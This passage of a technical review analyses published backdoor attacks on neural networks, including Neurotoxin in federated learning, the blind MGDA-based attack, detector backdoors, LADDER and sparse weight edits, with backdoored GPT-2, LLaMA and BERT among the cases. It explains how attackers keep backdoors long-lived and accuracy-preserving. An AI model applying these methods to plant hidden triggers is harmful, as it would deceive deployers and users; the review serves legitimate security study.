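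Wang and colleagues report main-task accuracy under attack only in graphs, so the best figures comparing rare and common inputs come from a later paper. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on image classifiers with both kinds of input. For the common inputs, the attacker relabelled 512 photographs from an ordinary class. For the rare ones, the attacker used the Southwest planes. The table gives clean accuracy just before and just after the attack, for a standard attack and for the paper's own method, also called Neurotoxin. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes instead of ten.

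| Dataset | Targeted inputs | Before | After standard attack | After Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One ordinary class | 67.5% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rare planes | 67.5% | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | One ordinary class | 39.9% | 47.5% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rare planes | 39.9% | 46.4% | 49.8% |

Accuracy rises in most rows because honest participants were still training the model on its main task. There is no run without an attack, so these differences don't isolate the attack's effect on accuracy, but the rows can still be compared with each other. On CIFAR-10, the model ended 12 to 13 points lower when the attacker targeted an ordinary class than when it targeted the planes, even though the main task had longer to improve (250 rounds against 200). On CIFAR-100 the gap disappeared. This is roughly what one would expect, because a class makes up a tenth of the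 test images in CIFAR-10 and a hundredth in CIFAR-100, so mislabelling a whole class can lower accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100.

Text triggers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts, starting from a clean accuracy of 16.65%. After the standard attack, accuracy was 0.16 points lower when the trigger was a three-word phrase and 0.35 points lower when it was one common word. The backdoor with the one-word trigger also disappeared sooner.

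### How long a backdoor lasts

Zhang and colleagues also measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker stops taking part before the backdoor's accuracy falls below 50%. Using rare inputs also makes a backdoor last longer. With one ordinary class as the target, the standard attack's lifespan was 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, where each honest participant had fewer pictures of the targeted class and so did less to correct the mistake.

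Neurotoxin applies the same idea to weights instead of inputs. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker finds the few percent of weights that changed most in the previous round's combined update and trains the backdoor only into the others, so honest participants rarely overwrite it. On one set of trigger sentences, excluding 5% of the weights raised the backdoor's lifespan from 44 rounds to 197, but excluding 45% reduced it to 6 because too few useful weights remained.

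The next table sets lifespan beside clean accuracy for the same trigger sentences. Clean accuracy was again 16.65% before the attack.

| Rounds attacked | Lifespan, standard | Lifespan, Neurotoxin | Clean accuracy after, standard | Clean accuracy after, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 67 | 16.50% | 16.42% |
| 60 | 18 | 110 | 16.51% | 16.53% |
| 80 | 44 | 197 | 16.50% | 16.46% |
| 100 | 55 | 235 | 16.54% | 16.34% |

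With Neurotoxin, the backdoor lasted about four to six times as long as with the standard attack, and the model's accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points lower. The largest gap came after 100 rounds, when accuracy under Neurotoxin was 0.31 points below its starting value, a loss of nearly one in fifty of the model's correct predictions. By the time the backdoor had faded, accuracy was back to 16.52%.

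Neurotoxin avoids the weights that the main task uses most. There is strong evidence that this makes a backdoor last longer, but none that it preserves clean accuracy better than the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the two attacks as having the same minor impact, which is fair for the Reddit model. On images, clean accuracy under Neurotoxin was about 3 or 4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about 2 or 3 points higher on CIFAR-100. They give single values with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size may be chance.

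Zhang and colleagues used norm clipping in every experiment, at the tightest setting that didn't slow ordinary training, but it didn't prevent the backdoors. The attacker sent many modest updates over 40 or more rounds instead of one enormous one, and limiting the size of each update is less effective against that.

### How many participants an attacker can control

All of these results depend on how much of the system the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of the literature assumes far too much control. For some leading attacks, researchers assume that 25% of participants are malicious. For Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

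Shejwalkar and colleagues tested smaller shares of malicious participants, using attacks that try to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. With plain averaging and 0.1% of participants training on poisoned data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters. With 0.01% of participants sending manipulated updates, it fell to 82.9% and 73.4%. They call this highly robust, which is generous given that one participant in ten thousand caused a ten-point loss on handwritten characters. Simple defences such as clipping did much better, keeping the loss below one point in most settings even with 1% malicious participants.

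Zhang and colleagues reply that this work concerns attacks on overall accuracy, whereas theirs concerns backdoors. This is a valid reply to the accuracy figures. A backdoor attacker wants to keep the model accurate, so a defence that stops attacks on accuracy could miss a backdoor on a few rare inputs. The objection about shares still applies, though, because the 0.5% to 1% in Wang and colleagues' experiments would be five to ten million phones in a system of a billion.

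Zhang and colleagues also understate the attacker's share of the system. They describe their weakest attack as poisoning about 0.2% of the system, because the attacker sent 40 of some 22,000 updates. But in each of those 40 rounds, the attacker was one of ten participants. If the server chooses participants at random from 8,000 devices, the attacker must control about 800 of them, or 10%, to have about one participant in every round. Their test with 100 participants per round is more realistic, since one malicious participant per round then requires about 1% of devices. In that test, the backdoor still lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin, compared with 56 with the standard attack.

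### Federated fine-tuning of language models

The same paper includes an early test on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million weights. It was easier to backdoor than the smaller Reddit model, and its backdoors lasted longer. Clean accuracy rose from 28.66% to about 30.32% during the attack, and differed by no more than 0.01 percentage points between the two attacks. These results fit the idea that a larger model has more capacity for both tasks, but without an unattacked run for comparison, they don't rule out some loss of clean accuracy.

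Much less is known about backdoors in the large models that companies now fine-tune. As late as October 2026, *FedGraph* (2026) called the impact of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues of federated instruction tuning, in which participants jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Poisoned examples, spread among honest participants, made up less than 10% of the training data, and the attack success rate exceeded 85%. This attack needs no control over anyone's device, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection about millions of phones doesn't apply to it directly. The attacker would instead have to get bad examples into the data that honest participants use, and 10% is a lot of data. The summary doesn't give clean accuracy.

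*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) does measure clean performance, but the attacker is the server that combines the updates. The experiments fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights, to answer questions in four subject areas. On clean questions, the quality of the poisoned models' answers was "nearly indistinguishable" from that of a model fine-tuned by ordinary federated averaging, both when the fine-tuning changed all the weights and when it trained only a small added set. This is weak evidence about how much a backdoor harms clean performance when the attacker is one participant among many, because a dishonest server doesn't have to overcome dilution or clipping.

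## Balancing the main task and the backdoor during training (2020–2024)

In the federated attacks of 2018, the attacker trained the malicious model and could try several mixtures of clean and backdoor examples before settling on one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied what they call a blind attack, in which the attacker cannot test mixtures this way. The attacker secretly changes the loss computation in a shared code library, which someone else later uses to train a model on private data. The attacker knows roughly what the code is for, such as classifying photographs, but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

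During training, the altered code computes the usual loss on each batch of ordinary examples. It also makes copies of the examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and computes a second loss on those. It then returns a weighted sum of the two in place of the usual loss:

blind loss = α0 × main-task loss + α1 × backdoor loss

The rest of the training runs as the victim wrote it. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe an optional third loss to hide the backdoor from detectors, but the experiments below don't use it.) The sum has the same form as the loss in ordinary poisoning, with α0 and α1 in place of 1 − p and p, but the code can change α0 and α1 at every step.

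### Why fixed weights can fail

Fixed values of α0 and α1 have to suit the data and the model, and the blind attacker knows neither. If α1 is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does badly on the main task. Setting α0 and α1 equal doesn't solve this, because it doesn't give the two losses equal influence. A loss affects the model through its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each network weight increases. The backdoor is usually much easier to learn than the main task, so its gradient may be large at first and shrink quickly, and a balance that works early in training can be wrong later.

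Fixed weights can balance conflicting tasks well, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's broader claim that no fixed pair is best is too strong. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a solution Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A model that minimizes a weighted sum with positive weights always meets this definition, because any model that improved one loss without worsening the other would have a lower sum. However, Sener and Koltun note that finding the weights that give the desired balance usually takes a computationally heavy search or a rule of thumb. The blind attacker can't search, since that would require training models and measuring them. The argument against fixed weights is much weaker for an attacker who controls the training and can therefore search.

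### How MGDA chooses the weights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun adapted to large neural networks. At each step, MGDA computes the gradient of each loss separately. It considers every mixture of the two gradients whose weights are at least zero and add up to one, and picks the shortest:

minimize the length of α0 × g_main + α1 × g_backdoor, where α0 + α1 = 1

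With two losses there is an exact formula:

α0 = (g_backdoor − g_main) · g_backdoor / |g_backdoor − g_main|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. MGDA uses 1 if the formula gives a value above 1, and 0 if it gives a value below 0.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with a main-task gradient of (0.2, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). The main task is nearly learned, so its gradient is short. The backdoor is new, and its gradient is five times as long. Lowering the first weight helps the main task, but raising it helps the backdoor.

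The difference between the gradients is (−0.8, 0.8). Its dot product with the backdoor gradient is 0.48 + 0.64 = 1.12, and its squared length is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. So α0 is 1.12/1.28 = 0.875 and α1 is 0.125. The combined gradient is 0.875 × (0.2, 0) + 0.125 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.1, 0.1). Equal weights of 0.5 would have given (−0.2, 0.4).

Gradient descent moves the weights against the combined gradient. For a small step, each loss falls by the step size times the dot product of its own gradient with the combined one. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

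| Weights on main task and backdoor | Combined gradient | Main-task loss | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (−0.2, 0.4) | rises by 0.004 | falls by 0.044 |
| 0.875 and 0.125 (MGDA) | (0.1, 0.1) | falls by 0.002 | falls by 0.002 |

With equal weights, the long backdoor gradient dominates and the main task gets worse. With MGDA's weights, which give the shortest mixture of the two gradients, both losses fall by the same amount. This is because the shortest mixture is at right angles to the line between the gradients, so it has the same dot product with each. If MGDA puts all the weight on one loss, the other falls at least as fast. Sener and Koltun cite Désidéri's proof that either the shortest mixture is zero or a small step against it improves every task.

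In the example, the backdoor loss falls 22 times more slowly with MGDA than with equal weights. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes an alternative to MGDA, notes that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods in practice, and that it can end at any Pareto-optimal point, with no control over which. The resulting model might therefore perform very well on the main task but have a weak backdoor, or the reverse.

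MGDA can also stop too early. If the network learns the backdoor so well that the backdoor gradient is zero, putting all the weight on the backdoor makes the combined gradient zero, and MGDA stops even if the main task is far from learned. Real gradients are noisy and rarely reach zero, but a very small backdoor gradient can still slow learning on the main task. This should matter less if the attack starts when the main task is almost learned, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov recommend to save computing time.

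Désidéri's result does not guarantee that a backdoor leaves main-task accuracy intact, for two further reasons. First, it covers only small steps of plain gradient descent on the current batch. The blind attack keeps the victim's own update rule, which in most of the experiments was Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales the change to each weight separately. A step with Adam may not go in MGDA's direction. Second, MGDA compares the model with itself one step earlier, while the backdoor's effect on accuracy is measured against a model that has no backdoor. These comparisons are nearly the same if the model is already trained. If it is training from scratch, the main-task loss could fall at every step and still finish higher than it would have without the backdoor.

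### Clean accuracy in the blind attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on a wider range of tasks than earlier work had. The largest used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained one ResNet18 from scratch for 90 passes over the data, adding the backdoor loss only after the main-task loss fell below a threshold. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 for five passes, using the backdoor loss throughout. Both models were trained to label any image with the trigger as "hen".

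| Main task | Backdoor | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with | Accuracy on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Pattern of nine pixels | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Physical object | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95% |
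| Counting faces | Identify four people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | A name makes the review positive | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The largest drop in clean accuracy is 0.4 points. This is much smaller than the 2.9 and 3.6 points that Gu and colleagues lost with some of their traffic-sign backdoors, but the tasks and networks differ. Ordinary poisoning of the same ImageNet models would be a better comparison, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report how much that lowers clean accuracy. Their ImageNet backdoor is also simple, because a network that can tell 1,000 kinds of object apart can easily recognise one fixed pattern. They say the backdoor task is much simpler than the main one.

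The fine-tuning results also lack a control model fine-tuned without the backdoor. The 69.1% is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, and the other figures are its accuracy after five more passes over the data. Those passes alone could have slightly raised or lowered the accuracy, so the loss of 0.2 or 0.4 points can't be attributed to the backdoor alone.

Some of the smaller tasks are more demanding. The face-counting model had to switch to recognising four particular people whenever one pixel in the photograph was dark. It did this correctly on 62% of the triggered photographs, compared with 4% without the backdoor. Its main-task accuracy fell by 0.4 points, or about ten of the 2,444 test photographs. For the film reviews, the trigger was a director's name that already occurs in some real reviews. This conflicts directly with the main task, but accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, or about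 five reviews in 5,000, because very few of the test reviews contained the name.

### MGDA against fixed weights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested whether MGDA made a difference on the two-digit task, because they expected the algorithm to help most with complex or multiple backdoors. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. Without a trigger, the model should read the number. One trigger should make it output the sum of the digits and another the product, so for 73 the answers are 10 and 21. The objective therefore has three losses, and for the comparison they gave each a fixed weight of 0.33.

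| Training | Reading the number | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed weights | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that main-task accuracy is better "by at least 3%" with MGDA than with fixed weights, but their figures show a gain of 1.56 points. The largest gap in any of the three columns is 2.04 points, for adding. They don't explain the discrepancy.

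MGDA did better than fixed weights on all three tasks, so its gain in main-task accuracy didn't come from weakening the backdoor. That makes this comparison fairer than most. With fixed weights, main-task accuracy was 1.28 points lower than that of the model without a backdoor, while with MGDA it was 0.28 points higher.

The experiment's weakness is its baseline, which gives each loss a weight of one third. The two backdoor losses together then have twice the influence of the main-task loss, which is like poisoning two thirds of the data in an ordinary poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues poisoned about 9%. An attacker who could train a few models would surely try a larger weight on the main task, and might recover much of the 1.28 points that way. Equal weights are a relevant baseline for a blind attacker, who can only guess, but the experiment doesn't show that MGDA beats well-chosen fixed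 weights.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov partly address this by also comparing MGDA with ordinary poisoning, in which they replaced a fixed fraction of the inputs in every batch with triggered ones. They report that MGDA outperformed ordinary poisoning at every fraction they tried, but they show this only in a plot, so the size of the advantage is unclear. This is the paper's best evidence that recomputing the weights helps, since the fraction of triggered inputs is the one setting that can be tuned in ordinary poisoning.

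### Are the gains larger than chance?

Two networks with the same design and training data usually reach slightly different accuracy, because training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report one figure per model and no spread over repeated runs, so an estimate of this variation has to come from another source.

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, before any attack, of ten networks of each of two common designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-110. Accuracy ranged from 93.25% to 94.00% for VGG-16, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and from 90.87% to 93.64% for ResNet-110, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the networks of each design differ only by chance, two VGG-16 networks would typically differ by about 0.3 points and two ResNet-110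 networks by more than one point.

By that standard, MGDA's lead of 0.28 points over the model without a backdoor is not meaningful, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov are right to call it only slight. The gain of 1.56 points over fixed weights would be clear for networks as stable as VGG-16 but not for ones as variable as ResNet-110. The digit network is small and its task is easy, which suggests low variation, but that is a guess. The improvement on all three tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures come from the same two models.

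In runs that measured the attack's time and memory use, the film-review model's clean accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The low and high ends were 0.3 and 0.2 points lower with the attack, less than the 0.7-point spread among runs without it. The attack plausibly reduces accuracy slightly, but a single pair of runs could easily miss the reduction or show a gain instead.

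The results for the fine-tuned ImageNet models are probably less noisy than any of these. The models all started from the same trained network and were updated in small steps, so they were unlikely to diverge much. Their accuracy losses of 0.2 and 0.4 points may well be real.

### The cost in time and memory

Normal training makes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The blind attack adds a forward pass for the triggered copies and two backward passes to find the weights with MGDA. Each extra forward pass also takes memory. Sener and Koltun had already found that computing a separate gradient per task roughly multiplies training time by the number of tasks, and devised a shortcut that needs only one backward pass. The shortcut is for networks whose tasks share most layers but have separate output layers, so it doesn't fit a backdoored classifier,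 where both tasks use the same output layer and the backdoor task has its own inputs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduce the overhead in other ways. The code can reuse weights that MGDA has already found, or start the attack only when training is close to convergence. The version with the least overhead, which they call the constrained attack, modifies only 10% of the batches and replaces half the inputs in each. They report that it reduces the overhead significantly, but give the amounts only in plots.

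The constrained attack is close to ordinary data poisoning. If half the inputs in 10% of batches carry the trigger, then 5% of all inputs do, which is an ordinary poisoning rate. The attacker saves time but gives up most of what distinguishes the blind loss from training on mixed data.

### MGDA for object detectors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, applied the same idea to object detection, the task of drawing a box around every object in a picture and naming it. Earlier backdoors for detectors had mostly changed the labels in the training data, for example by adding a false box near the trigger. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training and can write a new loss. In one version, called SPONGE, the trigger makes the detector report large numbers of objects that aren't there. In the other, BLINDING, it makes real objects disappear from the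 detector's output. The researchers use MGDA to balance the new loss against the ordinary one, for the reasons Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave.

Mean average precision, the usual score for a detector, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds objects, places boxes around them and names them. The table gives this score on clean pictures from two standard photo datasets, COCO and VOC, for two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. The last column shows results for the Object Generation Attack (OGA), an older attack that only adds false labels, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran for comparison.

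| Detector and data | No attack | SPONGE | BLINDING | OGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The MGDA attacks lost between 0.8 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy, more than any of the blind attacks on classifiers, and more than OGA in every row. But OGA is far weaker. On COCO pictures with the trigger, Faster R-CNN scored 17.0 after OGA, 6.6 after BLINDING and 0.4 after SPONGE. Making a detector fail everywhere in the picture is a bigger change than adding one false box, so a larger loss of clean accuracy is reasonable. Three other label-changing attacks in the same comparison lost about 2.5 points on average, against 1.7 for SPONGE and BLINDING, and also did less damage when triggered.

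It isn't clear how much of this is due to MGDA, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no run with fixed weights in its place. They did remove parts of the backdoor loss one at a time, and they varied the poisoned share of the data and the trigger's size, opacity and pattern. They also weighted the parts of the backdoor loss by hand, using 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for SPONGE.

### Searching for triggers instead of weights

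*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) also avoids fixed weights, but it assumes an attacker with much less control. The attacker can only add poisoned images to a dataset that someone else will train on, so they can't change the loss and can optimize only the trigger. The trigger should be easy for the model to learn reliably, hard for people to notice, and able to survive ordinary image processing such as compression.

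One attack searches for triggers with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with ten random triggers, and in each of 20 rounds it combines and mutates them to make new ones and keeps the best. To score a trigger, it poisons some data and fine-tunes a surrogate model on it for 20 epochs, since the victim's model isn't available. One trigger ranks outright above another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one (Pareto dominance). The search produces a set of triggers that balance the goals differently, so the attacker doesn't have to assign a weight to each goal.

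Liu, Qiao and colleagues support this approach with an experiment on fixed weights. They trained triggers on CIFAR-10 with a weighted sum of the attack's loss and the size of the trigger, repeating each setting ten times. Most changes in the weights had very little effect, but raising the attack's weight from 0.425 to 0.475 turned faint, unreliable triggers into visible, effective ones. At 0.45, the results varied widely between repetitions. This is good evidence that a fixed balance can be hard to find, though it concerns the trigger's visibility rather than clean accuracy.

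Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that the search alone kept many impractical triggers, such as very faint ones that hardly worked. They therefore set a preferred value for each goal and favour triggers close to those values. These values are probably easier to choose than weights because they have a clear meaning, but the attacker still has to choose them by hand.

More important for clean accuracy, the method doesn't balance the main task against the backdoor. Its first objective sums the loss on clean and poisoned images, as ordinary poisoning does. The victim then trains normally on data in which 5% of the images are poisoned. The drops in clean accuracy below are for this trigger and for the trigger of Gu and colleagues, also with 5% of the images poisoned.

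| Dataset | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean cost, trigger of Gu and colleagues | Clean cost, LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.81% | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.55% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60% | 2.70 | 0.40 |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.20% | 2.66 | −0.37 |

Liu, Qiao and colleagues report that LADDER lowered clean accuracy by 0.23 points on average. The average drop is 0.38 points without CelebA, where accuracy rose. The older trigger lowered accuracy by 1.45 points on average. LADDER's attack success rate was above 99.5% on all five datasets and higher than the older trigger's on each, so the smaller drop didn't come from a weaker backdoor. Both attacks use ordinary poisoning, so the choice of trigger alone seems to have preserved more than a point of clean accuracy, comparable to what MGDA preserved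 over equal weights in the two-digit task.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), which tests a backdoor detection method, also measured ordinary poisoning with the trigger of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using a similar network. Clean accuracy was 93.6% with the backdoor and 93.7% without it, so a better trigger could recover almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured a drop of 1.09 points for the same trigger. The two sources also disagree about which attack reduces accuracy more. In *Prompting the Unseen*, the WaNet attack reduced it by 1.1 points, more than the older trigger did. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that WaNet reduced it by 0.83 points, less than the older trigger did.

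Differences in the training recipe or the poisoned share may explain some of this, and chance may explain the rest. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements the blind attack and 19 others under common conditions. Its authors observe that attack performance often fluctuates a lot between repeated evaluations because the examples to poison are picked at random. They also complain that papers tend to compare new methods with only a few older ones, on only a few models and datasets. On CIFAR-10, at least, two measurements of the same baseline differ by more than the 0.77 points that LADDER saved.

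## Keeping the backdoored model close to the original (2020–2022)

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack ran inside the victim's training, so it could use all of the victim's clean data. An attacker who downloads a finished model may have only a few hundred clean examples, or examples from a related task. Training on a mixture of these and triggered examples then preserves accuracy poorly, because it maintains the model's behaviour only on inputs like those in the mixture. A network with millions of weights can fit 64 clean sentences perfectly and still get much worse at other sentences. Recomputing the balance between the two losses at each step doesn't solve this, since both losses still come from the same few examples.

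From 2020, several groups added terms to the objective that keep the backdoored model's weights or outputs close to those of the original.

### A two-weight illustration

Consider a network with only two weights. This is an illustration, not a model of any real network. The attacker changes the weights by a and b, and the clean loss rises by

clean loss = ½(100a² + b²)

The numbers 100 and 1 are the curvatures of the loss, which measure how steeply it rises as each weight moves away from its original value. Changing the first weight raises the loss a hundred times as much as changing the second by the same amount. The backdoor works if the changes to the two weights, a and b, add up to 1, so the attacker can split that total between them in any way.

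The shortest change with a + b = 1 is (½, ½), which raises the clean loss by 12.6. The change that raises the clean loss least falls almost entirely on the second weight. Substituting b = 1 − a and setting the slope of the clean loss to zero gives 100a = 1 − a, so a = 1/101 and b = 100/101. This change raises the clean loss by 0.495.

Ordinary poisoning finds the change that adds the backdoor with the least increase in clean loss, without an extra objective for doing so. Suppose the backdoor loss falls by one unit for each unit of a + b, and the training data contain η triggered examples for each clean one. Training stops where the gradients of the two losses cancel for each weight, at 100a = η and b = η. The second weight therefore changes 100 times as much as the first, as in the solution that raises clean loss least, and η sets only the total size of the change. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues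 (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, derive this result for any number of weights.

If the loss on the attacker's few clean examples hardly depends on the first weight, its curvature in that weight might be 0.1 instead of 100. Training then minimizes ½(0.1a² + b²), which puts most of the change on the first weight. The loss on the attacker's data is tiny, but the true clean loss rises by 41.3. Adding a distance penalty of ½(a² + b²), with strength 1, moves the solution back towards an equal split and reduces the rise to 20.9.

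| Clean data and penalty | a | b | Rise in true clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean data, shortest change | 0.500 | 0.500 | 12.6 |
| Representative data | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| Representative data, distance penalty | 0.019 | 0.981 | 0.500 |
| Unrepresentative data | 0.909 | 0.091 | 41.3 |
| Unrepresentative data, distance penalty | 0.645 | 0.355 | 20.9 |

Training to convergence with a mixed loss on representative clean data already finds the solution that harms main-task accuracy least, so extra loss terms matter mainly when clean data are scarce or narrow. Penalizing distance from the original model halves the damage from unrepresentative data, but even a very strong penalty reduces it only to 12.6. With representative data, the penalty makes the result slightly worse.

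This conclusion assumes that the original model is exactly at the minimum of the clean loss and that the loss has constant curvature, which holds only near that minimum. It also assumes that the two weights don't interact in the clean loss and that training runs until it stops improving. The backdoor is treated as a linear constraint on the weights, whereas in a real network its effect on the loss changes as the weights move. The numbers are losses, which don't translate directly into points of accuracy.

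### Limiting the change in each weight

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, start from a trained classifier and allow each weight to move by at most ε. Within that limit they minimize

loss on triggered inputs, with the attacker's label + λ × loss on clean inputs, with the original model's predictions as labels

After each training step, Garg and colleagues move any weight that has passed the limit back to it. They chose the limit because changes that small resemble the rounding errors from storing a model at lower precision. The second term of the objective protects clean accuracy. They had the full training data and added a triggered copy of every example, so their experiments show how a weight limit works when clean data are plentiful.

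The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for three networks of increasing depth. Each cell shows the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, then the attack success rate.

| Limit on each weight | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4.66, 18.1% | 4.09, 36.8% | 3.93, 75.4% |
| 0.005 | 4.21, 90.6% | 1.91, 99.4% | 1.32, 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.72, 99.8% | 0.86, 99.96% | 1.04, 99.99% |
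| 0.02 | 1.45, 99.95% | 0.82, 99.95% | 0.75, 99.98% |
| None | 1.27, 99.98% | 0.52, 99.99% | 0.38, 99.99% |

For all three networks, the unlimited attack lost the least clean accuracy and was at least as successful as any limited one. The two-weight example shows the same pattern. If neither weight may change by more than 0.5, the equal split is the only solution, and it raises the clean loss by 12.6. A limit of 0.7 allows (0.3, 0.7), which raises the clean loss by 4.7, and the solution with the smallest increase becomes available only when the limit reaches 0.99. A tight limit forces the attacker to spread the backdoor over many weights, including those that the main task depends on.

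Garg and colleagues similarly suggest that training mostly serves the backdoor when the weights can change only slightly, and can serve both the backdoor and main-task accuracy when they can change more. Some of their text classifiers fit this explanation. One classifier's accuracy on film reviews fell from 79.96% to 72.76% with a limit of 0.005, but only to 79.76% with no limit.

On two other text datasets, the unlimited attack raised clean accuracy by as much as 3.2 points. Garg and colleagues think the extra copies of some examples may have helped. They don't report results for a classifier trained further without a backdoor, so the original classifiers may have had room to improve, which would hide some of the accuracy lost to the backdoor.

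They also varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 with the limit fixed at 0.01. Higher values brought clean accuracy closer to the original model's but weakened the backdoor. An attacker faces the same trade-off when choosing what share of the data to poison.

### Changing only a few weights

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, limit how many weights change instead of how far each one moves. Their starting objective is

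loss on the mixed data + λ × number of weights changed

Gradient descent can't minimize a count, because the count jumps from zero to one as soon as a weight moves at all. They therefore replace it with the sum of the absolute changes:

loss on the mixed data + λ × Σ |new weight − old weight|

After each step, they shrink every change by a fixed amount and cancel any change smaller than that, so many weights return exactly to their old values. In the two-weight illustration, the sum of absolute changes is 1 for every split between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Unlike a squared distance, this penalty therefore doesn't push the solution away from the split that least reduces clean accuracy. It gives no protection when the attacker's data are unrepresentative.

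Another of their methods worked better. It starts by training all the weights. Every few steps, it restores the original values of the weights that have changed least and freezes them, until only a chosen number can still change.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about a single-layer classifier with d weights, of which the attacker may change m. The VC dimension of a set of models is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the models this attacker could produce is at least m and at most 2(m + 1) log₂(ed/(m + 1)), where e is about 2.72, provided m is less than roughly 0.37d. Allowing fewer changes therefore reduces the variety of models the attacker can produce. However, the theorem doesn't limit how far any one of those models differs from the original on clean inputs, so it only indirectly supports the claim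 that sparse changes do less harm.

The experimental support is stronger. The next table compares ordinary poisoning with the method that restores weights, using the full training data with half of it poisoned. The text tasks, IMDB and SST-2, are to judge whether a film review is positive. The text model is BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, and the image model is a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights.

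| Task | Clean accuracy before | Weights changed | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.59% | All | 93.26% | 100% | 0.697 |
| IMDB | 93.59% | 1,000 | 93.49% | 100% | 0.941 |
| SST-2 | 92.03% | All | 90.14% | 100% | 0.511 |
| SST-2 | 92.03% | 1,000 | 92.09% | 99.55% | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.87% | All | 92.72% | 98.56% | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.87% | 500 | 94.01% | 98.25% | 0.819 |

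Changing 500 or 1,000 weights saved 0.2 to 2 points of clean accuracy at nearly the same attack success rate. Zhang, Ren and colleagues ran each setting three times, and in all three tasks the accuracy after the sparse attack did not differ significantly from the original.

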